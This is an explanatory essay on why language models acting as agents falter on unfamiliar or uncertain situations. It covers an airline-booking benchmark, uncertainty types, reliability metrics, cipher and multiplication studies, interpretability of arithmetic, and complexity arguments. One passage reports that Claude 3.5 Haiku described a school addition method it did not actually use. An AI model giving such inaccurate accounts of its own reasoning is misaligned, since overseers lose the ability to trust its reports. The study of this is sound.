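# Why language models struggle with uncertainty and unfamiliar situations when they do the reasoning for agents

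## What does a language model do inside an agent, and what counts as an unfamiliar situation?

A large language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to follow a given text. An AI agent runs such a model in a loop. The model receives a description of the situation, chooses an action such as a database query, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle bookings. The language model is the agent's reasoning module, the part that chooses each action. The surrounding software, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, memory and tools and carries out the actions.

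Critics of this arrangement often argue that the model only approximates reasoning, using patterns from its training text. If so, its decisions should become less reliable when a situation differs from that text, when information is missing, or when many steps depend on one another.

### From the next token to an action

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model takes the tokens so far (the context) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

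Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Developers can change these probabilities by dividing the scores by a number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at a temperature of 2. Rare tokens are therefore more likely to be chosen at high temperatures than at low ones, which favour the usual continuation (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Text Generation*).

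In the main stage of training, the model repeatedly guesses the next token of existing text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true token more probable. Later stages reward whole answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks. These stages shift the probabilities considerably, but the model still produces one token at a time. The training distribution is the range of situations that the data from all stages covered, and how often each occurred.

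An action is also text. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs in an agreed format, and the harness recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Many models first write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, which they also generate token by token. One decision with its result is a step, and the whole sequence of steps in one attempt is a trajectory. Trajectories can be long. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, on the company's programming agent, mentions hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, with the context growing throughout.

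*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's loop with three rules. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and the last observation. The next observation, such as a customer's reply, depends on that action and the state. A fixed rule then updates the state. The state consists of a log of the interaction, which the agent can read in full, and the database, which it sees only through its tools. The agent can therefore reason soundly from its log and still be wrong about the database.

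### Three steps of an airline agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that serves simulated airline customers. The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which change the database, and a written policy to follow. The policy doesn't allow flight changes on basic economy tickets, but any customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking. After that, customers can cancel a basic economy ticket only if the airline cancelled the flight, or if they bought insurance and have a health or weather reason.

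Imagine a customer who bought a basic economy ticket 20 hours ago. She gives her user ID and reservation number and asks the agent to move her Monday flight to Wednesday.

At the first step, the context contains the policy, the tool descriptions and her message. The model writes a call to the lookup tool, and the harness returns her record, which lists her ticket class and booking time and shows that she has no insurance.

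The second step is harder because the model has to connect the ticket class with the ban on changes, and the time of booking with the 24-hour rule. It should then write a message that explains that the agent cannot change the flight but can cancel it for a refund and book a new one, and asks for her explicit agreement.

She agrees, and at the third step the model calls the cancellation tool, which triggers the refund. The tool does not check the fare rules, so the same call would have triggered the refund even if the ticket had been 30 hours old.

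To see how much of this a model could do from habit, Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the instructions of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. In a parallel test set in a shop, its success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because the shop's rules are close to common sense and the model could mostly guess them. On the airline tasks, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-4o had evidently been using the airline's unusual rules when it had them, though not well enough to solve most tasks.

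Those scores are from 2024. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 54% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on 50 of the airline tasks, but it used a different harness, so these scores are not directly comparable with the older ones. Progress has also been uneven. On τ²-bench, the successor test, Oh and colleagues found that Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded on 96.5% of telecom support tasks but only 44.7% of retail tasks.

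### A weak claim and a strong one

The criticism has two forms, and people often switch between them without noticing. The weak form is that an agent becomes less reliable as its situation becomes less like the training data. We can test this by measuring success rates. The strong form is that the model never carries out a procedure and only imitates the results of one. A procedure here means a series of operations that gives the right answer for any input of the right kind.

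The procedure for applying the 24-hour rule is to subtract the time of booking from the present time and compare the difference with 24. According to the strong claim, the model doesn't do this calculation and instead produces the reply that usually follows similar text. For a ticket bought 20 hours ago, the model would give the same correct message either way. Its replies would differ in unusual cases, such as when the airline sets its limit at 31 hours.

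If the model failed on the unusual case, that would support the weak claim but not establish the strong one, because the model might have a real procedure that breaks on some inputs, or might fail to start it. If the model succeeded consistently across many unusual values, that would count against the strong claim.

Imitation can also be good enough. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a customer-service agent that collects details for a form. With enough recorded conversations to learn from, it could know what to ask "just by reciting past interactions". They accept that this would mostly work, but worry that the agent might follow the pattern blindly and ask for something the customer has already told it.

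### Five departures from the training data

A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is rare or absent in the training distribution. OOD situations vary both in how far they depart from that distribution and in how they differ from it.

Customers can word the same request differently, for example by writing "get me out of this booking" instead of asking to cancel. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as robust to such changes in wording if it does equally well on rephrased instructions.

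A situation can be unfamiliar even when each part of it is familiar. The airline's policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, but it lets customers upgrade those tickets to a higher cabin and allows flight changes there. Read literally, these rules let a customer upgrade first and then change her flight. A model could have encountered each rule many times without encountering this combination.

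Problems can be longer than usual. Our customer has one reservation, but a travel organiser might have six, with different ticket classes and booking times. In the shop test, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse on tasks that required more database changes, and they traced 19% of its failures to resolving only part of a request.

A situation can be unfamiliar because the rules have changed. If the airline cuts the cancellation window from 24 hours to six, the conversation looks almost the same as before, but the right answer is different. *LUNA* (2023) distinguishes a shift in the inputs, p(x), from a shift in the relation between input and correct output, p(y|x). A rephrased request is the first kind of shift, and the shorter cancellation window is the second. The second kind is harder to notice because the inputs may look normal.

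Finally, the environment can behave in a new way. Suppose the cancellation tool starts returning "pending" and completes the refund only after the customer approves it in an app. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a difference of this kind in the telecom part of τ²-bench, where both the customer and the agent can operate the system.

Researchers study wording, combination, length and rules mostly by altering familiar problems, and new behaviour by putting agents into environments built for the purpose.

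### Why nobody can say exactly what is OOD

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models. Even with access, they could not be sure whether a situation was unfamiliar to a model, because a web-scale corpus is too large to read and there is no agreed way to measure how far an input is from the training data. For example, it is unclear whether a fare rule in Portuguese counts as close to the same rule in English. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the size of the corpora as a main reason why so few researchers have worked on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs for these models. Test tasks can also leak into the training data. Yao and colleagues published their airline tasks in 2024, so the training data of any model trained since may include them.

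Researchers fall back on four substitutes.

Researchers can train a small model from scratch on text they know. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors. The researchers then put one error into each of a chosen share of the words, so they knew that the errors were new to the model and how many there were. The drawback is that such a small model may behave differently from a commercial one.

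Researchers can alter a familiar problem and compare the scores. The experiments in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) include a paraphrased question, a passage of 128 words instead of the original 10 to 64, and a multiple-choice option with a false statement about which answer is correct. This isolates one change, but some changes make a problem harder regardless of what someone has seen before.

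Test designers can rule out memorised answers by writing new tests or keeping existing ones secret. But even a new problem may be of a type that appeared many times in the model's training data, so it isn't necessarily unfamiliar.

Researchers can also estimate how rare a text is from its frequency in a public corpus or from the probability a model assigns to it. But a public corpus is only a proxy for the real training data, and a model's probabilities also reflect other things, such as awkward phrasing. Frequency still matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites Kalai and Vempala's proof that a model whose probabilities match its corpus must make up some arbitrary facts. The minimum rate at which it does so depends on how common it is for such facts to appear only once in the training data.

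### Chance, missing knowledge and unclear instructions

Unfamiliar and uncertain are different things. A bizarre fare rule can be perfectly clear, and a routine request can leave a lot open.

Some uncertainty comes from chance. The agent cannot know whether Wednesday's flight will leave late, so the best it can do is mention the risk. Some comes from missing knowledge, as when the time of booking is in the database but the agent has not looked it up. Some comes from an unclear instruction. If a customer with two reservations writes "cancel my flight", the agent should ask which one they mean.

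Researchers call uncertainty that comes from chance "aleatoric" and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge "epistemic". Lin and colleagues class unclear requests as aleatoric. Kirchhof and colleagues put them in a separate category, which seems right for agents, because an agent can resolve the doubt by asking one question, while more training data wouldn't help. Unclear requests are also common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a count in which 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries were ambiguous.

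Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what the agent can do. If the time of booking is missing and the agent has only the conversation so far, it can't resolve the uncertainty, but if it can call a tool, one lookup is enough. The definitions conflict even for a single prediction. Suppose a learner has worked out that a coin lands either always heads or always tails, but not which. Its missing knowledge is at a maximum if measured by how much the remaining explanations disagree, and close to zero if measured by how many are left. In practice, an agent needs to work out whether a lookup, a question to the customer, or neither would help.

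A model's token probabilities don't show whether it is unsure what the customer wants or has lost track of a detail it needs. If the model knows how to cancel either of two reservations but can't tell which one the customer means, it may give each reservation number a probability of 0.5. It could give the same probabilities if it understood the request but had lost track of the right number.

### Measuring success and confidence

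A system is capable if it can do a task at all, and reliable if it does the task every time, still does it when small details change, and gives warning when it will fail. If rephrasing customers' requests cuts an agent's success rate from 60% to 45%, for instance, the agent keeps three quarters of its performance. Rabanser and colleagues also report, separately, how much harm the failures do, because an average would hide a rare disaster.

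Three measures separate capability from reliability over repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. For example, two agents might each succeed in half of their attempts, but Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and never the others, while Agent B has an even chance on every attempt at every task.

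| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Agent B can do nearly every task but can't be trusted with any of them. An airline could give agent A the tasks it solves and leave the others to staff.

Researchers estimate these figures from a limited number of trials. If an agent succeeds at a task in c of n trials, pass^k is the share of all groups of k trials that contain only successes, and pass@k is the share that contain at least one. For example, ten trials form 45 pairs. If eight of the ten trials succeed, both trials succeed in 28 pairs, so pass^2 is 62%, and at least one succeeds in 44 pairs, so pass@2 is 98%. The researchers then average over tasks.

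Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated agent that states 80% confidence on each of 100 requests succeeds on about 80 of them. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the attempts that succeed from those that fail. It is usually measured by AUROC, the fraction of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Confidence scores assigned at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5. If three successes had confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two failures had 0.7 and 0.3, the success would rank higher in five of the six pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83.

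An agent can have either property without the other. If it succeeds on 70% of requests and always states 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which customers need a human. An agent that states 99% confidence before each success and 98% before each failure separates the two perfectly, but anyone who takes those numbers literally will trust it far too much.

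## Do language models carry out reasoning procedures or approximate them?

Next-token training rewards a correct prediction however the model arrived at it. Training could therefore produce a procedure for subtracting one time from another, or a collection of patterns that usually give the same answer. To find out which, researchers have given models tasks where the two would lead to different answers, and have traced the calculations inside the models.

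### Easy ciphers and hard ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the models' training objective, next-token prediction (also called autoregression), to predict where models would fail. They expected accuracy to depend on how common the task is in Internet text, how probable the correct answer is as text and, to a lesser degree, how probable the input is. They expected this even for deterministic tasks, where only one answer is correct, however improbable it is as text.

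Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input, P(output | input), is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). The first term measures how well an answer fits the input, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. In a deterministic task, only the correct answer fits the input, so how common it is shouldn't matter. But a trained network rarely gives wrong answers a fit of exactly zero, so a common wrong answer can score higher than a rare correct one.

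For example, one coded sentence in their tests decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose a model gives "owl" a fit of 0.95 and "own" a fit of 0.05, but "own" is 1,000 times more likely to end such a sentence. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.95 for "owl" and 50 for "own", which strongly favors the wrong word. GPT-4 did answer "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a good predictor of text will tend to behave as if it calculated these two factors, not that models actually calculate them.

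The main experiment used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Anyone who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2, but some shifts are more common than others. Textbooks use a shift of 1 as the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The other 22 shifts are rare.

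The researchers told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which shift to undo, showed them one worked example and gave them 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on each of the three common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and less than 3% on every other one. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift. GPT-4's results for the common shifts fit the prediction less well, because it did better on 1 and 3 than on 13, which is by far the most common shift in the public web corpus that the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents.

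With the cipher's shift kept at 13, GPT-4's accuracy was 51% on ordinary sentences and 13% on sentences made improbable by unusual words in a shuffled order. On ciphers it had hardly learned, it often wrote fluent but unrelated text. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be, that is the question". Bayes' rule would lead us to expect such answers when the input gives the model almost no guidance.

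GPT-4 showed the same pattern on other tasks:

| Task | Usual version | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit), or by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers upwards, or downwards | 82% | 80% |

The sorting of numbers serves as a control. Web text mentions both orders with similar frequency, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both.

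A general procedure for shifting letters would have worked equally well for shifts of 2 and 3, so GPT-4 was evidently not using one. But most of these tests asked for an immediate answer, with no chain of thought, and McCoy and colleagues say they measured which tasks are harder, not which are impossible.

### Does a chain of thought remove the effect?

OpenAI's o1 offered a good test because the company had used rewards to train it to write a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave an early version some of the same tasks. Most of the gap in scores between common and rare tasks disappeared. For instance, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters.

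o1 was still less accurate when the correct answer was improbable. On the shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable ones.

The researchers also suspected that some tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference between common and rare versions. They made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with the letter "i", which forced o1 to compare later letters. It then did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did worse on the rarer shift of 12 when the answer was less probable. It also generated far more hidden tokens for rare ciphers and second-letter acronyms than for the common versions, even though its accuracy was almost the same. On the other three pairs of tasks, the number of tokens hardly differed.

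Recall doesn't easily explain o1's success on rare ciphers. More plausibly, o1 worked through the letters in its chain of thought but still sometimes replaced an unlikely word with a likely one. OpenAI hides the chain of thought, so outsiders could count its tokens but not read them. If this explanation is right, o1 was carrying out a procedure imperfectly, which the strong claim doesn't predict and we wouldn't want from an agent.

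An airline's agent could have the same difficulties. Applying a 31-hour cancellation limit is a rare task, and refusing a request that most airlines grant is an improbable answer. An agent that reasons at length should handle both better than GPT-4 would have, though probably not as reliably as it handles the usual cases.

### Multiplication and familiar fragments

Multiplication is another way to test whether a model follows a procedure, because the method taught at school works for numbers of any length. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) breaks each multiplication problem into a graph of small operations. To calculate 7 × 49, for example, we multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write 3 and carry 6, multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, add the 6 to get 34, and write 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. Longer numbers need more operations, in longer chains.

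With no special training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication problems right and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers grew. To test whether the models simply lacked practice, researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering nearly every problem up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. It did no better on larger problems when they added the written working to its training, or when they kept training it long after its scores had levelled off.

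GPT-3's wrong answers to multiplication problems often contained correct digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so any number ending in 7 times any number ending in 9 gives a product ending in 3. A model can learn this shortcut without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues predicted such shortcuts by measuring how much each input digit reveals about each output digit, and found that the models had learned them.

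They also counted how often the partial calculations in each test problem had occurred in the training data. These calculations were significantly more frequent for problems the model solved than for problems it got wrong. The researchers concluded that the model was matching partial calculations it had seen rather than applying general rules.

The count alone cannot establish this. Some fragments may be both common and easy, for example because they involve zeros or small digits, so a model with a real but error-prone procedure could show the same correlation. Stronger evidence comes from problems with four digits by two, a size left out of that training run, where 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the written working. In those cases, the model can't have got its answer just by following the steps it wrote down.

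Dziri and colleagues' experiments are strong evidence that GPT-3 did not learn long multiplication from a large number of short examples. They don't prove that transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can't learn it this way. The researchers say their budget limited how far they could extend the training, and they invite better-funded teams to go further.

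### Many small rules for one subtraction

Scores are only indirect evidence of how a model gets its answers. Researchers can test explanations based on scores by changing the numbers inside the model while it runs.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that four openly available models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, use to do arithmetic. They gave each model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the model's original answer less probable, the component had contributed to that answer. In Llama 3 8B, the components they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to do the arithmetic.

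Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, so it ends up with the highest total. The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

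To check that the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29% from a starting level of 95% on problems that matched the rule, and by less on other problems. The collection of rules also explains some of the errors. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, it had plenty of relevant neurons, but together they raised the correct answer's score slightly less than usual.

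This looks much more like approximation than the school method. However, Llama 3 8B reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model reading one digit at a time might work differently. They also chose the types of rule themselves, from patterns that people can recognise.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

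Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a more organised method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built a simplified copy of the model from interpretable parts, used it to trace how the model reached an answer, and checked the result by changing the original model.

For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel paths in the model. One adds "something near 36" to "something near 60" and estimates a total near 92. The other looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

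Combining a rough estimate with a memorised table of last digits can give an exact sum. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than five, the nearest number with the right last digit is always the correct sum.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no sign that it had used this method. They suggest that it learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add through a separate process. An agent may therefore misdescribe how it reached a decision, even when the decision is correct.

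The model also used the same parts in other tasks. In one academic citation, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which started around 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, and the part that looks up 6 plus 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the part for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A model that had only memorised the answer to "36 + 59" would have no such part to reuse.

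The researchers also found intermediate steps outside arithmetic. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside these two steps.

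We should be careful about generalising from these cases, because Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. Still, one confirmed case refutes the claim that models never combine intermediate results.

### A small network that learned an exact procedure

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a complete procedure in a much smaller network. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, much as hours do on a clock. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

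The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but still failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the two angles using a standard identity:

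cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. For 100 + 50 and k = 14, the correct answer 37 scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. But for k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the correct answer scores high on all five. When the researchers removed the frequencies for those five values, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the other frequencies, it did slightly better than before.

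Other networks have learned other solutions. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two methods, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza". It also describes work in which transformers split the addition of longer numbers into a separate stream for each digit. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the change Nanda and colleagues observed as a shift from memorising facts to understanding the principle behind them.

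Nanda and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn a procedure by being trained to predict. But their network had only one task, saw almost a third of all possible cases, and learned the procedure only when the training also penalised large internal numbers. A commercial model has to learn a vast number of tasks, and it may never see an airline's unusual fare rule until it has to apply it. Dziri and colleagues looked for grokking by continuing to train GPT-3 on multiplication, but didn't find it.

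The strong claim also assumes that procedures and patterns are alternatives, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition falls between the two. It combines memorised tables and rough estimates in a fixed way that gives exact answers over some range of inputs. For someone who relies on an agent, how wide that range is matters more than whether we call the method a procedure.

### Does limited computation make some tasks impossible?

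*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) makes the more sweeping argument that it is mathematically impossible for language models to do tasks above a certain complexity. The argument attracted press attention in January 2026.

A transformer that represents each token as a list of d numbers performs roughly N² × d operations to process N tokens. The number of operations depends on the length of the prompt, not the difficulty of the question. On the Sikkas' computer, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra puzzle.

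Some tasks need more operations than that. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that more computing time makes it possible to solve more problems, a result called the time-hierarchy theorem. The Sikkas conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" when a prompt contains a task whose required operations grow at least as fast as n³, where n is the size of the problem. They add that a second agent could not check the first one's work on such tasks. One of their examples is a salesperson's shortest route through 20 cities. Checking a proposed route against every alternative would mean comparing about 10¹⁷ routes.

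The Sikkas' limit applies to only one pass through the model. Their figure of 109 billion operations covers reading the 17-token prompt once, at about two operations per token for each of the model's roughly 3.2 billion parameters. But a model makes another pass for every token it writes. The Sikkas' first example is to list every string of k tokens drawn from a set of two, which gives 2ᵏ strings. For k = 10, a model that wrote out all 1,024 strings would make thousands of passes. Similarly, a processor can do only a limited amount of work in each clock cycle, but it can run long programs over many cycles.

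The time-hierarchy theorem proves that hard problems exist, but not that a particular task needs as much time as the most familiar way of doing it. In one example, the Sikkas assume that the checker compares all 10¹⁷ routes. The Held–Karp algorithm, an exact method from the 1960s, needs on the order of n² × 2ⁿ steps, or about 420 million for 20 cities, which an ordinary computer can manage quickly.

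Checking an answer can also take less computation than finding it. Multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, by the school method takes about n³ operations. To check whether the product is C, we can pick a random list r of n zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes only about n² operations and catches a wrong C at least half of the time. Repeating the check 20 times, with a new r each time, makes the chance of missing an error less than one in a million.

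### What a written chain of thought adds

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations, however long the problem is. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studies how a transformer's limits change when it can write intermediate tokens before it answers.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve every size of some simple problems. Examples are deciding whether a path connects two points in a network and tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps.

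A short chain of thought helps only a little. If its length grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the cups. If the length can grow polynomially with the input size n, such as n² or n³, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include the n³ tasks for which the Sikkas' theorem predicts unavoidable failure.

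In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each new token records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved in one step. The transformer determines the symbol at the current tape position by retrieving the last one written there from its earlier tokens. Each pass does a small, bounded amount of computation, but the number of steps can grow as long as there is room for more tokens.

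This result concerns what some transformer could do with suitable internal numbers. Training may not find those numbers, and a real model may make a mistake at any step. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore answer the claim of impossibility but give no reason to expect real models to be reliable.

Sikka and Sikka anticipate part of this objection. They doubt that extra reasoning tokens help, because each token still comes from the same limited operation and because models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. The first reason is weak because many limited operations can add up to a large one. The second is a fair practical point, since the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, more than most models could write out in one response. But an agent with a programming tool could write a short program that lists the moves. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that combinations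 of models and other programs can do more than a single model. Most agents that companies use are combinations of this kind, so we can learn little about them from the theorem.

### Newer models and machine-checked proofs

Much of the evidence for approximation comes from old models. McCoy and colleagues retested their predictions on a version of o1 from September 2024. The multiplication scores are for GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the two studies of arithmetic inside language models used models from 2024 or earlier. It would be a mistake to treat GPT-4's 2% on a shift of 2 as a description of today's agents. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the two arithmetic studies on the leading commercial models, because doing so requires access to the numbers inside a model.

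Recent results in mathematics are further evidence against the strong claim. Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. A model is unlikely to score that high on such difficult problems by matching familiar fragments. But a correct final answer can come from faulty working, as it often did in GPT-3's multiplication.

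Machine-checked proofs address that doubt. Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, so text that merely resembles a proof would not pass. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. For those with Lean proofs, people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended result.

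These proofs are very hard to reconcile with the claim that models can only imitate the results of reasoning. They are weaker evidence about reliability, because a model that found a valid proof once in 100 tries would still produce valid proofs if a checker discarded the failures. The airline's agent, however, usually has one chance to cancel the right ticket, and its cancellation tool does not check the fare rules.

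## How much does performance fall when a familiar problem is altered?

If a model has a general procedure for a problem, it should do about as well when researchers change the problem but not the method of solving it. With most models, researchers can only guess how familiar the original problem was. One group avoided this by controlling everything its models were trained on.

### Letter puzzles with known training data

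In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on letter puzzles. Each puzzle gives a short string, such as APPL, and two operations to apply in order. A rotation moves every letter 13 places in the alphabet, which turns APPL into NCCY. A shift moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPL into PPLA. The training examples include a chain of thought, so for a rotation followed by a shift, the model learns to write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN.

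When the test used the same pair of operations as the training, the models got both the steps and the answer right every time. The researchers then trained a model on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth, which was shifting twice. The model had practised shifting as both the first and the second operation, but it solved only 0.01% of these puzzles. When the test included an operation that never appeared in the training, it solved none.

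On the double shift, the model always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave a wrong final answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it was copying the most similar pair from its training. Its rare successes fit this explanation. Rotating ANAN and shifting ANAN both give NANA, so a model that uses the wrong operation still gets the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (about 0.006%) have this property, but that is enough to account for the score.

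The opposite happened when a model trained only on rotating and then shifting had to shift and then rotate. It got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the model could write the steps it had practised and still arrive at CCYN. The researchers then added an operation that reverses the string. Order matters here because shifting APPL and then reversing it gives ALPP, while reversing it first gives PPAL. A model trained on one order got nothing right when tested on the other.

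Changes in length were just as damaging. A model trained on four-letter strings solved no puzzles with three or five letters, and it tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. After further training on puzzles with two operations, two larger models that had already learned ordinary language, Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, solved every puzzle with two operations and none with one. With three operations, LLaMA3-8B solved none and Qwen3-14B solved 0.26%.

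To vary the format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the puzzles. With 5% of this noise, LLaMA3-8B's score fell from 100% to 32%, and Qwen3-14B's fell to 10%. With 30% noise, both scored about 1% or less.

### How much can letter puzzles tell us about large models?

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. Let B be the largest possible penalty for a wrong answer, and let Δ be the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. With high probability,

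test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

The formula sets an upper limit on the error but doesn't predict its size. If the test and training cases don't overlap, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The formula also holds for any system that learns from examples, including one that has learned the exact procedure and never makes a mistake. The case for a "mirage" therefore depends on the experiments.

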